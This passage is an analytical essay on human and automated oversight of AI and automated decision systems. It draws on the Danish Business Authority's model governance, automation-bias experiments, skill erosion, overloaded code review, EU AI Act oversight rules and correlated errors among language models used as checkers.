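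Input envelopes keep out data that is too poor for the model to read correctly. The lab read identity documents with a ready-made program called PassportEye, which at first gave very bad results because people photographed their documents in any light and against any background. The program turned out to be sensitive to the angle of the picture. The lab had not written PassportEye, but it could rotate the pictures first, and the results became more reliable.

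An output envelope limits what a model's result can do, so a wrong result does not take effect by itself. The agency's models typically produce a probability or a flag, and a person makes any final decision that affects a company. Asatiani and colleagues also describe this person as the last boundary envelope, so the two categories overlap here.

A function envelope rules out using a model for certain purposes, even if it would be accurate. This prevents results that are correct but contrary to the purpose of the decision. Asatiani and colleagues found no discussion of such limits at the agency, and suggest that the law had already fixed what each system was for. One of their quotations makes this doubtful. James, who led the lab, said that a model using income data, which is secret in Denmark, needed extra governance so that the agency would not go "outside our initial intentions". He was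 worried about purpose, although the researchers discuss his remark in relation to controlling data.

### When is an unexplainable model acceptable?

*Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), a companion article for managers, describes how the agency chose a model other than a neural network to detect fraud among new companies. A case worker cannot see fraud by looking at a registration, so they need to know why the model flagged it. The lab therefore chose gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can give some sense of which factors mattered most. James said it had also performed best when the lab compared several models.

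Whether this makes the fraud model explainable is debatable. The researchers called it explainable in 2020, but their 2021 article gives gradient boosting as an example of a technique that makes decision trees far harder to explain. A case worker can use a list of important factors to decide where to look, but she can't use it to trace the decision as F-Secure's analysts could with a rule.

Asatiani and colleagues also warn managers against using envelopment too soon. For many problems, several models are almost equally accurate, and people can probably understand at least one of them. James said that in most cases the agency had lost very little performance by insisting on transparency. An organisation has no reason to build envelopes around an unreadable model if a readable one works as well.

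### From a scanned document to a decision

For the signature project, the agency needed documents that people had already labelled as signed or unsigned to train and test the model. Steven, a data scientist, said he had about 6,000 labelled documents and set some aside for testing. He asked specialists whether this test set gave an accurate picture, and they said it did.

When somebody founds a company, the agency receives an image of the founding document. The filter checks that the image shows a document. The model, a neural network, then estimates the probabilities that the document has a handwritten signature, a digital signature or no signature. If the model classifies the document as incomplete or its confidence is low, a case worker checks the document and rejects it only if the signature really is missing.

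If the founder phones to ask why, the case worker can answer that he looked at the document and found no signature, so he never has to explain the network. Steven said this is why the agency can "get away with" using one.

But that answer explains only the agency's decision, and the check behind it covers only some of the model's errors. In 2021 Asatiani and colleagues wrote that a case worker always verifies a decision suggested by a customer-facing model. But in their 2020 account of the signature project, case workers check only the documents that the model classifies as incomplete or classifies with low confidence, and the others move on to the next stage of processing. This check catches a signed document that the model wrongly flags, but it may miss an unsigned document that the model classifies with high confidence as signed.

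### What does moving the threshold do?

A threshold is the probability at which the software flags a case. For some models, the lab suggests a threshold and the case workers are free to change it. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of changing the threshold. The model examines 1,000 documents, 50 of them unsigned, and flags a document if the probability of a missing signature reaches the threshold.

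| Threshold (invented) | Documents flagged | Unsigned documents found | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| 50% | 60 | 42 | 18 | 8 |
| 20% | 168 | 48 | 120 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% gives the case workers 28 more documents to check, 12 of which are unsigned. Lowering it again, to 20%, adds another 108 documents, of which only six are unsigned. This may still be worthwhile for signatures, because a case worker can dismiss a false positive at a glance. In the fraud project, a false positive leads to an investigation and possibly a delay for an honest founder, so a case worker might sensibly choose a higher threshold and miss more fraud. Mark, another data scientist, said that the right measure depended partly on how much time the case workers had, and that the lab discussed it with them each time.

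Changing the threshold trades false alarms for misses or the reverse, but it does not help the model tell signed documents from unsigned ones. It can even hide that the model has got worse. If false alarms increase, annoyed case workers can raise the threshold until the alarms stop, which returns their workload to normal but makes the model miss more than before.

### Muting, evaluation and retraining

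Case workers can also mute a model, or switch off its output. James described a case in which they found a model's results useless and muted it, and the lab then took it down and retrained it. Jason said that being able to mute a model or move its threshold had done a lot to make staff accept the technology. It also lets people who notice an error stop it at once, even though the repair will take longer.

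Muting depends on somebody becoming annoyed enough to do it. The agency therefore also evaluates its models at set intervals. Nagbøl and Müller (2020), in *X-RAI*, describe the four questionnaires they developed for this purpose:

1. Before the agency uses a model, staff describe its purpose and data, how far anyone can explain it, and what would follow from each kind of error.
2. They also write an evaluation plan. It sets out who will meet and how often, what data they will use, what percentage counts as success, and when they should retrain or mute the model.
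3. At each evaluation, they record how many cases they examined, whether performance has changed, and how and why anyone has moved the threshold. They then decide whether to keep the model, retrain it or shut it down.
4. If they choose retraining, they write down the suspected cause, any suspicion of bias, which training data they can reuse, and which other models depend on this one.

For the evaluation, a case worker who would normally do the model's task judges a set of cases, and the participants compare her answers with the model's. This can help them find and correct errors without understanding the network. For example, they might find that the model missed 12 unsigned documents and that ten of them had a company stamp where the signature should have been. The lab can then collect more such documents, add them to the training data and retrain the model. It should also test the new version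 on ordinary documents, because retraining can make the model wrong on cases it used to get right.

Collecting the examples may take the most time. Nagbøl and Müller point out that labelling takes longer when the cases of interest are rare. If 5% of documents were unsigned, staff would have to go through about 4,000 to find 200.

By 2020 the agency had tried the questionnaires on nine models and made them mandatory for every model from the lab. Nagbøl and Müller reasonably call this a success in terms of adoption, but staff had used the evaluation form only five times, on three models, and the retraining form twice. The article gives no error rates from before and after the agency introduced the questionnaires, so it shows that the agency adopted a routine but not that its models improved.

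Nagbøl's 2022 thesis, *Theoretical and practical approaches to the responsible management of artificial intelligence*, sets out five challenges in evaluating AI systems and five design principles to meet them. A new version of *X-RAI* (Nagbøl, Krancher and Müller, 2024) extends the framework to a system's whole life, after six years of designing and using it with the Danish Business Authority. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes the agency's strategies for systems that become less accurate or more biased after deployment, and offers four lessons for other organisations.

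These accounts suggest that the agency kept evaluating its models, but they come from the people who designed the framework. The agency also paid 956,657 kroner towards their 2022 to 2024 research project, according to the IT University of Copenhagen. Nagbøl's profile at the AI, Data & Analytics Network says he has worked for the drug company Novo Nordisk since 2024. An outside evaluation of how the routine has worked since he left would be more useful than another report from its designers.

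### When the world changes without notice

Daniel, a case worker on the fraud project, recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud. Other departments wanted the model to find more cases exactly like the ones they had seen, but he said it no longer made sense to look for bakeries, because the same businesses were now selling flowers or making computers.

A model that had learned the old pattern would keep flagging honest bakers and miss the fraudulent florists. Case workers investigate the companies that the model flags, so they would soon notice that the bakers were honest, but nobody would investigate the florists. As with F-Secure's soft mode, an evaluation that examined only flagged cases would miss the florists too.

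The agency could check a random sample of the companies that the model had let through. This would work well for signatures, where a case worker can see the right answer immediately. In the fraud project, it might take months to establish whether a new company was honest, and meanwhile the model would keep making the same error. The evaluation form includes a question about coming legislation, which helps with announced changes but not with unannounced changes in how people commit fraud.

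The toy animal shows a similar weakness in the boundary envelope, which is another instance of the frame problem. The agency built its filter after a tester happened to try something the developers had not thought of. The filter keeps out toys, but the next unexpected input may be a document of a kind the model has never seen.

### When the case workers are wrong

The agency's case workers help to label the training data, judge the model's results and decide whether it needs retraining. If they share a mistaken belief, this routine will not reveal it. For example, they might all believe that a certain kind of digital signature is invalid. The model would learn to reject such signatures, and the case workers would agree with it at the evaluation, so its measured accuracy would be excellent.

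Existing records can contain many errors. Asatiani and colleagues report that 25% of companies had the wrong industry code, which is why the agency wanted a model to check the codes. If the lab had trained the model on the register as it stood, a quarter of its examples would have been wrong. Getting better labels takes more work. For example, two case workers could label the same documents separately, without seeing the model's answer, and discuss the cases on which they disagree. This would expose individual mistakes, but exposing a misunderstanding that everyone shares would require someone from outside, such as a lawyer or a company that appeals.

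### When somebody uses the model for something new

The bankruptcy model is the clearest example of this risk among the eight projects. It uses data from the Danish business register and annual statements, but its users are consultants in Early Warning Europe, a network that helps struggling companies in Denmark and elsewhere in the European Union. The agency is not responsible for how they use it. David, a case worker in the network, said the agency handed the model over only with training and documentation, so that the recipients would at least know the logic of using it.

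Training and documentation are useful, but weaker than the envelopes at the agency, where the same case workers see the results every day and can have the model retrained. Accounting habits and insolvency law differ between countries, so a model that works in Denmark may mislead a consultant elsewhere. Documentation also cannot prevent someone from using a model to decide which companies should not get a loan when it was designed to find companies that need help. A function envelope is meant to prevent such misuse, but it is the only kind of envelope that the study did not find.

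Asatiani and colleagues admit that they could not examine the long-term effects of envelopment. Their evidence that it works is mainly that the agency deployed models without any great harm that interviewees knew of. Envelopment is a sensible design, but nobody has compared the agency with an organisation that used similar models without envelopes.

### Can this work for general-purpose language models?

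The signature model has one task and three possible answers, whereas a general-purpose language model can accept and produce almost any text. An organisation that buys a language model also usually has no control over its training data. In *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, Penttinen, one of the researchers on the Danish study, recommends envelopment for the most powerful and least explainable systems. But the only research he cites is the two articles on the agency and a 2024 study of lightweight automation, so his evidence does not show that the approach works for language models.

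Some uses of a language model are narrow enough to test against a labelled sample. An agency could have a model sort incoming letters into 12 categories and reject any answer that is not on the list. Case workers could label a sample of letters and compare their answers with the model's, as they do for signatures. The test would not need to cover the model's other abilities, because the agency would accept only the 12 categories. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, because an update could alter the results even if the agency had retrained nothing.

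Netcompany's *Paving the way for AI in Danish government* reports that the Danish Business Authority uses generative AI for software maintenance. Netcompany, which supplied the system, claims that it cut the time for one kind of software upgrade from 60 hours to 12, though this figure doesn't measure errors. Software maintenance is still a fairly safe place to start, because programmers can test the upgraded software before any company depends on it.

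An assistant that answers whatever case workers ask is much harder to test, because nobody can list the questions in advance. Published tests are of limited help. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviews 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents built on language models. The reviewers checked whether the benchmarks used realistic tasks and data, covered work relevant to the public sector, and measured cost and fairness as well as success. No benchmark met all the criteria. The reviewers used a language model to help classify the papers, so some individual verdicts may be wrong, but an agency still cannot rely on a published score in place of its own tests.

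The Dutch research organisation TNO is developing a toolkit to help organisations build such tests. TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing* (2026) states that no single method always works, and proposes a repeatable series of evaluations suited to each context, including human judgement of the output. The Danish agency already does something similar with its questionnaires, but some outputs take a person more work to judge than others. A case worker can see at a glance that a signature is missing. If an assistant summarises a 40-page annual statement and leaves out a large debt, the summary may still read well, and she will discover the omission only by reading the statement herself.

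## How well do people catch automated errors, and does their skill last?

Few organisations can have a person check every automated decision, so the number of errors they correct depends on which decisions people check as well as how carefully they check. Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a month and 200 of them are wrong. The staff have time to check 1,000. If they pick these at random, about 20 will be wrong. If they recognise 60% of these errors, they will correct about 12 of the 200.

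Now suppose the software flags a tenth of its decisions as doubtful, perhaps because the model's confidence was low, and this tenth contains 70% of the errors. The staff do the same amount of work, but 140 of the decisions they check are wrong, and they correct 84 of them.

| How the agency picks its 1,000 checks (invented numbers) | Errors among them | Corrected if staff recognise 60% | Corrected if staff recognise 90% |
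|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| By a flag that captures 70% of errors | 140 | 84 | 126 |

Better reviewers make little difference while the agency checks at random, because even perfect ones would correct only 20 errors. With a good flag, reviewers who improved by the same amount would correct another 42.

### Why check any decisions at random?

The flag leaves 60 errors among the 9,000 decisions that nobody checks. Like the Danish signature check, a flag based on low confidence misses the mistakes the model makes with high confidence, and it will keep missing them. The agency also needs to know how many of the errors the flag catches, which it can estimate only by checking decisions that the software did not flag.

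A formula gives the number of random checks needed for a given chance of checking at least one wrong decision. If a share p of the decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision has a 1 − p chance of being correct. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Among the unflagged decisions, the error rate p is 60 in 9,000, or about 0.67%. A hundred random checks have a 49% chance of including an error, and 300 have an 87% chance. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the errors she sees, her chance of finding at least one in 300 checks drops to about 70%. For a rarer error that affects one decision in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

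A sensible agency would therefore spend most of its time on flagged decisions but also check a few hundred of the others. It would correct fewer errors this month than if it checked only flagged decisions, but it may find errors that its flag has been missing.

### Do people correct an error when the evidence is in front of them?

The 60% in the example is an assumption. The true figure depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. To measure this bias, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work that already had a wrong grade.

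The suggested grade was always 5 out of 10. Beside the student's work, teachers saw a list that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw work with only one right answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also varied whether the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague or an AI system, and assigned teachers to the four combinations at random. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one, which would be three points if the teacher kept the 5.

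| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "human" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The study's main result is that the distance was 22% larger when the grade came from an AI. This applies only to the harsh grades, and it is an estimate adjusted for differences between the teachers, their subjects and their counties. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points, with a plausible range from about 0.1 to 0.5, while the unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both percentages describe how far off the grades were, not how many errors the teachers missed.

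For the lenient grades, the label naming the supposed grader made no statistically significant difference. Goulas and his co-authors say that teachers corrected these errors equally well under both labels, but the corrections were arguably poor under both, since teachers ended up further from the fair grade than they did with the harsh grades. Complaints are unlikely to catch the remaining errors, because few students would report a generous grade.

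The researchers suggest that the AI label protected harsh grades because teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result, because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade. The researchers also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

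Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that she was most surprised by the contrast between the teachers' low opinion of AI and their behaviour. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences may be due to chance. Organisations should at least not assume that their keenest users of AI will be their best reviewers.

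The task was artificial. Each teacher graded one exercise, no student's future depended on the grade, and the checklist made the fair grade easy to work out. Real grading is more ambiguous and teachers do it when they are tired, which could make them rely on the AI more or trust their own judgement more.

### Does it matter what a company calls its software?

Some companies have started to present AI agents as colleagues. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that one manager described an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong at the manager's organisation, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

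Wiles works at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the managers to take part in an experiment and analysed the results of 813 of them. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

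They scored the reviews with F1, a measure that combines the share of planted errors a manager found with the share of the manager's objections that were justified. For example, if the documents contain 12 errors and a manager raises 10 objections, 5 of them justified, the manager scores about 0.45.

Across all 813 managers, the label did not significantly affect any of the main outcomes. The average score under the "AI tool" label was 0.48, so these experienced managers missed many errors or objected to much that was correct, whatever the researchers told them about the author.

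The result that made the news concerns only managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents. Their average score was 0.44 under the "AI tool" label and about 0.07 lower under the "AI employee" label, a drop of 16%. When they divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, they gave themselves about nine fewer points and the AI about eight more under the "AI employee" label. In The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, a reprint from The New York Times, Wiles says managers usually feel answerable for a team member's mistake but do not seem to feel this way about an AI employee's.

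The same managers asked for another person's review more often, in 72% of cases instead of 50%. The researchers treat this as relying on others. But some of the requests were reasonable, because the rules paid managers to ask for help if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and these managers had done worse.

The drop is a hint that needs testing in another experiment. If the 23% also holds for those who finished, the group had fewer than 200 managers, or about 60 for each label. The experiment in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) was registered before the managers took part, but the public entry does not mention comparing organisations with and without AI on their charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the researchers planned this comparison or found it in the data. The labels also came with different histories. Managers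 in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some may have trusted ALEX-3 because of its longer record rather than its label.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an employee. It leaves out that the study found no detectable effect across the whole sample, and that the 18% drop occurred in only one group. A company that read only this summary might rename its AI agents and expect better checking, although the name made no detectable difference for most of the managers in the experiment.

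### Does review still improve results?

Review still made grades much more accurate in the grading experiment. Every suggested grade was three points off, and the teachers reduced the average error to between 1.4 and 1.9 points. Even in the worst combination for the AI label, where the suggested grade was too harsh, they removed nearly half of the error.

People can also contribute when the task is harder than reading a checklist. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of assessing whether results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. Teams of people who used AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without AI. The result is therefore stronger evidence for keeping people in charge than for giving them an AI assistant.

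Warning people that an AI can make errors may also help. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, about 200 people classified samples with help from an AI that gave biased advice. Afterwards, 93% of those warned about possible errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. This is a weak measure, because people only had to notice some errors. The two groups also gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. According to the paper's title, people who were warned picked up less of the AI's bias themselves, which is the more important benefit.

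### What happens when the software is nearly always right?

Salovaara and colleagues cite a 2006 article by Butler and Gray for the danger of dependable software. The article argued that an organisation can seek reliability by standardising and automating its work, or by relying on people who stay alert and adapt when something unexpected happens. Automation can undermine this alertness by making errors rare. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 random decisions a day will find an error about every two and a half days. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.1%, she will find one about every 50 working days. All her other checks will confirm that the software was right, and she may reasonably conclude that she is wasting her time.

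More reliable software can still leave the public better off, even if staff catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose staff check all 10,000 decisions. If 200 are wrong and staff catch 60% of them, 80 errors remain. If only ten are wrong and staff are so bored that they catch just 20%, eight remain. The danger is that a faulty update could make the software wrong in hundreds of cases when staff are no longer checking carefully.

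Butler and Gray's theoretical argument would imply that people who rely on good software for years become worse at judging its results. A case study of accountants gives this some support.

### The accountants who forgot how to do it by hand

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied AccComp, their name for an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years the firm used a program to automate its clients' fixed-asset accounting.

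Fixed assets are things like machines and buildings that a company uses for years. The company spreads their cost over those years as depreciation, and may have to spread it differently for tax than in its accounts. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and in the first year the company writes off €10,000 in its accounts and €25,000 in its tax return. Someone has to track the €15,000 difference, and a new difference every year, for every machine. Otherwise the mismatches accumulate until their source is hard to find. A specialist at the national association of accounting firms said that every accountant should in principle be able to handle depreciation.

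AccComp then removed the program because it wanted a simpler set of IT systems. The replacement automated less of the work, and the accountants found they had forgotten how to do the rest. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, felt unsure how to do the task, and John, a team leader, acknowledged that their skills had eroded (the names are pseudonyms). The staff had to relearn the work by doing it, which was laborious, and iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that the firm's clients had major problems as a result.

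Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. Relying on the program made staff complacent: they assumed all was well without knowing whether it was. They paid less attention to what the program was doing, did less to maintain their own skills and checked its output less closely. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". As their skills declined, they needed the program more and so practised even less. The work was still finished on time, so neither the accountants nor their managers had to notice the decline.

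The firm discovered the loss of skill when it removed the program, but its accountants had probably become worse at checking the program's figures long before. An accountant who cannot calculate a depreciation figure herself can hardly tell whether the program's figure is plausible. The usual statistics may also hide the decline. If staff at the invented agency that checks flagged decisions go from recognising 60% of errors to 30%, their corrections fall from 84 to 42. A manager who looks only at the number of corrections could easily conclude that the software has improved.

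The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, three of whom did not work at AccComp. The researchers set out to study how accountants saw automation, and three experienced accountants unexpectedly told them about their difficulties. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before, during or after the seven years, so the study relies on what people remembered. The accountants also disliked the extra manual work, which may have affected how they described losing the program. The study gives a plausible account of how skill disappears, but it cannot show how quickly or how often this happens.

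Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people can safely lose a skill that technology has made obsolete, but see a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. AccComp's accountants were in this position, since the firm still had to deliver correct accounts.

One remedy would be to have every accountant do a few cases by hand each month before seeing the program's figures. This would keep them in practice, and their answers would be an independent check on the program. It would take time that the program was supposed to save, so a manager who doubts that the problem exists is unlikely to approve it.

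### More changes than people can read

Reviewers can also fail because they have too much to review. Software companies are a good place to study this because they keep detailed records. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the program.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, obtained these records from a medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of AI coding tools, and they reached the target in April 2026.

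By then the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
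| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed many more pull requests than before, but could not keep up. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the 89% figure also holds for early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

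An approval without comment can mean that a reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, or that they glanced at it and clicked "approve". Both leave the same record, so a company cannot tell them apart by counting approvals.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a repair soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and these measures do not cover failures in service or code that will be hard to maintain. The number of repairs per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been using their new speed to fix old faults or repairing new ones, and the data are consistent with either.

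Some of the human reviews the company gave up may have been unnecessary, since a person adds little by approving a corrected spelling mistake. But the company lacked evidence that the unreviewed changes were the safe ones, which it could have gathered by checking a random sample of them.

Other studies suggest that this company is not alone, although its case may be extreme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for those with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it.

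Developers have begun to use AI to cope with the volume of changes to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Using AI to choose which changes to review has the same weakness as the agency's flag if nobody samples the changes it passes over. Automated review also creates some work, because 89% checked whether an AI's comments were valid.

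### Can a law rely on human oversight?

Many governments let officials use algorithms only if a person oversees them. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies are harmful because the promise of oversight makes it seem safe for an agency to use an algorithm it should not use at all. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

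The experiments only partly support the first objection. The teachers missed much of an obvious error but removed a good deal of it, so "unable" is too strong when the evidence is visible. The word may be about right for an official who has two minutes and sees only a score. Green's second objection does not depend on the exact catch rate. If a system wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of people and officials catch half the cases, thousands may still go without, and the agency can point to its human reviewers.

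The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

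These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a reasonable first step, and the experiment with warnings suggests it can help, but it is unlikely to be enough. The Greek teachers were already sceptical of AI, yet many of them did not catch the harsh grades.

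Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the use and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then examine the case. Others draw a milder conclusion from the same failures and want to give overseers better conditions.

Training is the most common proposal. Goulas and his co-authors recommend teaching people about bias and typical patterns of error, and Megalokonomou told Dolan she is developing such a course for teachers. Since the teachers most confident with technology did no better in the experiment, lessons in how to use AI would probably not help much. A trainee would learn more from grading work after seeing a wrong suggestion, then finding out how far it had moved her grade from the correct one.

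Reviewers also need enough time for each case. At 15 minutes a case, the agency's 1,000 monthly checks take 250 hours, or about one and a half full-time posts. If the agency doubles the number of decisions, still requires a check on one in ten and hires nobody, reviewers have seven and a half minutes for each check. The rule is the same, but the software company's figures suggest how reviewers respond to having less time.

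Training and time are wasted if overseers have no authority to disagree. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a large German bank whose loan officers had to justify automated decisions to customers but could not override them. The software might give "unstable financial situation" as the reason for rejecting someone with a steady income and no open loans. The officers were embarrassed to admit that they did not understand this, so they gave familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when these had nothing to do with the decision. The article does not establish that the rejections were wrong. But the bank ought to investigate decisions that puzzle its officers, and embarrassment gave them a reason to hide their confusion.

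Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Writing that authority into a job description is easier than making sure people can use it. If officials have to write a page of explanation each time they overrule the software, and get no credit for being right, they will learn to agree with it.

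An organisation can test whether these measures work by planting errors, as Wiles and colleagues did in their documents. Suppose the agency mixes 50 decisions it knows are wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work, and the reviewers catch 30. Their catch rate is about 60%, although with only 50 cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The agency has to remove the planted decisions before they affect anyone. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a reviewer who easily spots a birth date in the wrong century may still miss a plausible but wrong income. Reviewers should not be able to tell when a test is under way, or it will measure how carefully they work when they know somebody is watching.

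Planted errors also help the agency interpret its random checks. If reviewers catch only 60% of planted errors and find 12 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, the agency can estimate that the sample contained about 20 errors. That is an error rate of 2% rather than 1.2%, or about 200 errors in all 10,000 decisions.

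## Can a second automated system do the checking?

The second detection engine in F-Secure's product came from a subcontractor. An analyst told Salovaara and colleagues that the subcontractor got its malware samples independently of F-Secure. Its engine might therefore recognise kinds of malware that F-Secure had never come across.

Even F-Secure's engine and its partner's may not have been fully independent. If both companies had worked from the same samples, malware missing from those samples could have got past both engines. Their samples probably overlapped if the partner took part in the industry's sample exchange. Salovaara and colleagues do not report how often the partner's engine caught malware that F-Secure's had missed.

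A second system can check every decision, while people have time for only a few. Its value depends largely on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it checks.

### What is independence worth?

Suppose a main system misses 10% of errors, and so does the system that checks it. If their misses are independent, the checker misses a tenth of what the main system missed, and 1% of errors get past both. But if the checker misses 60% of what the main system missed, 6% get past both. Out of 1,000 errors, that leaves 60 instead of 10. The checker's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, so its supplier could truthfully advertise the same figure.

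The correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 if the two systems' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. If both systems have error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, this is about 0.06, as in the bad case above.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of 14,042 questions, answered by 71 models, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 12,032 questions, answered by 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

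Even unrelated models could agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture, and more accurate models agreed more even when they had neither in common. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the agreement among accurate models, since they would all be marked wrong for giving the same right answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public sign of a connection between them. An organisation that buys models from two suppliers could therefore end up with two that are nearly identical.

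These figures matter to an organisation that has a second model answer the same question and investigates only when the answers differ. Suppose the checker is also wrong on 60% of the main system's errors, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The organisation then misses 36% of the errors, because two different wrong answers still prompt an investigation. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the organisation misses the full 60%.

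Asking more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an organisation without the answer key could not have known which model was right.

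In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

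Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), to work out how many independent voters would provide as much information as n voters with an average correlation of ρ. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters. At this correlation, adding more models could never raise the result above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

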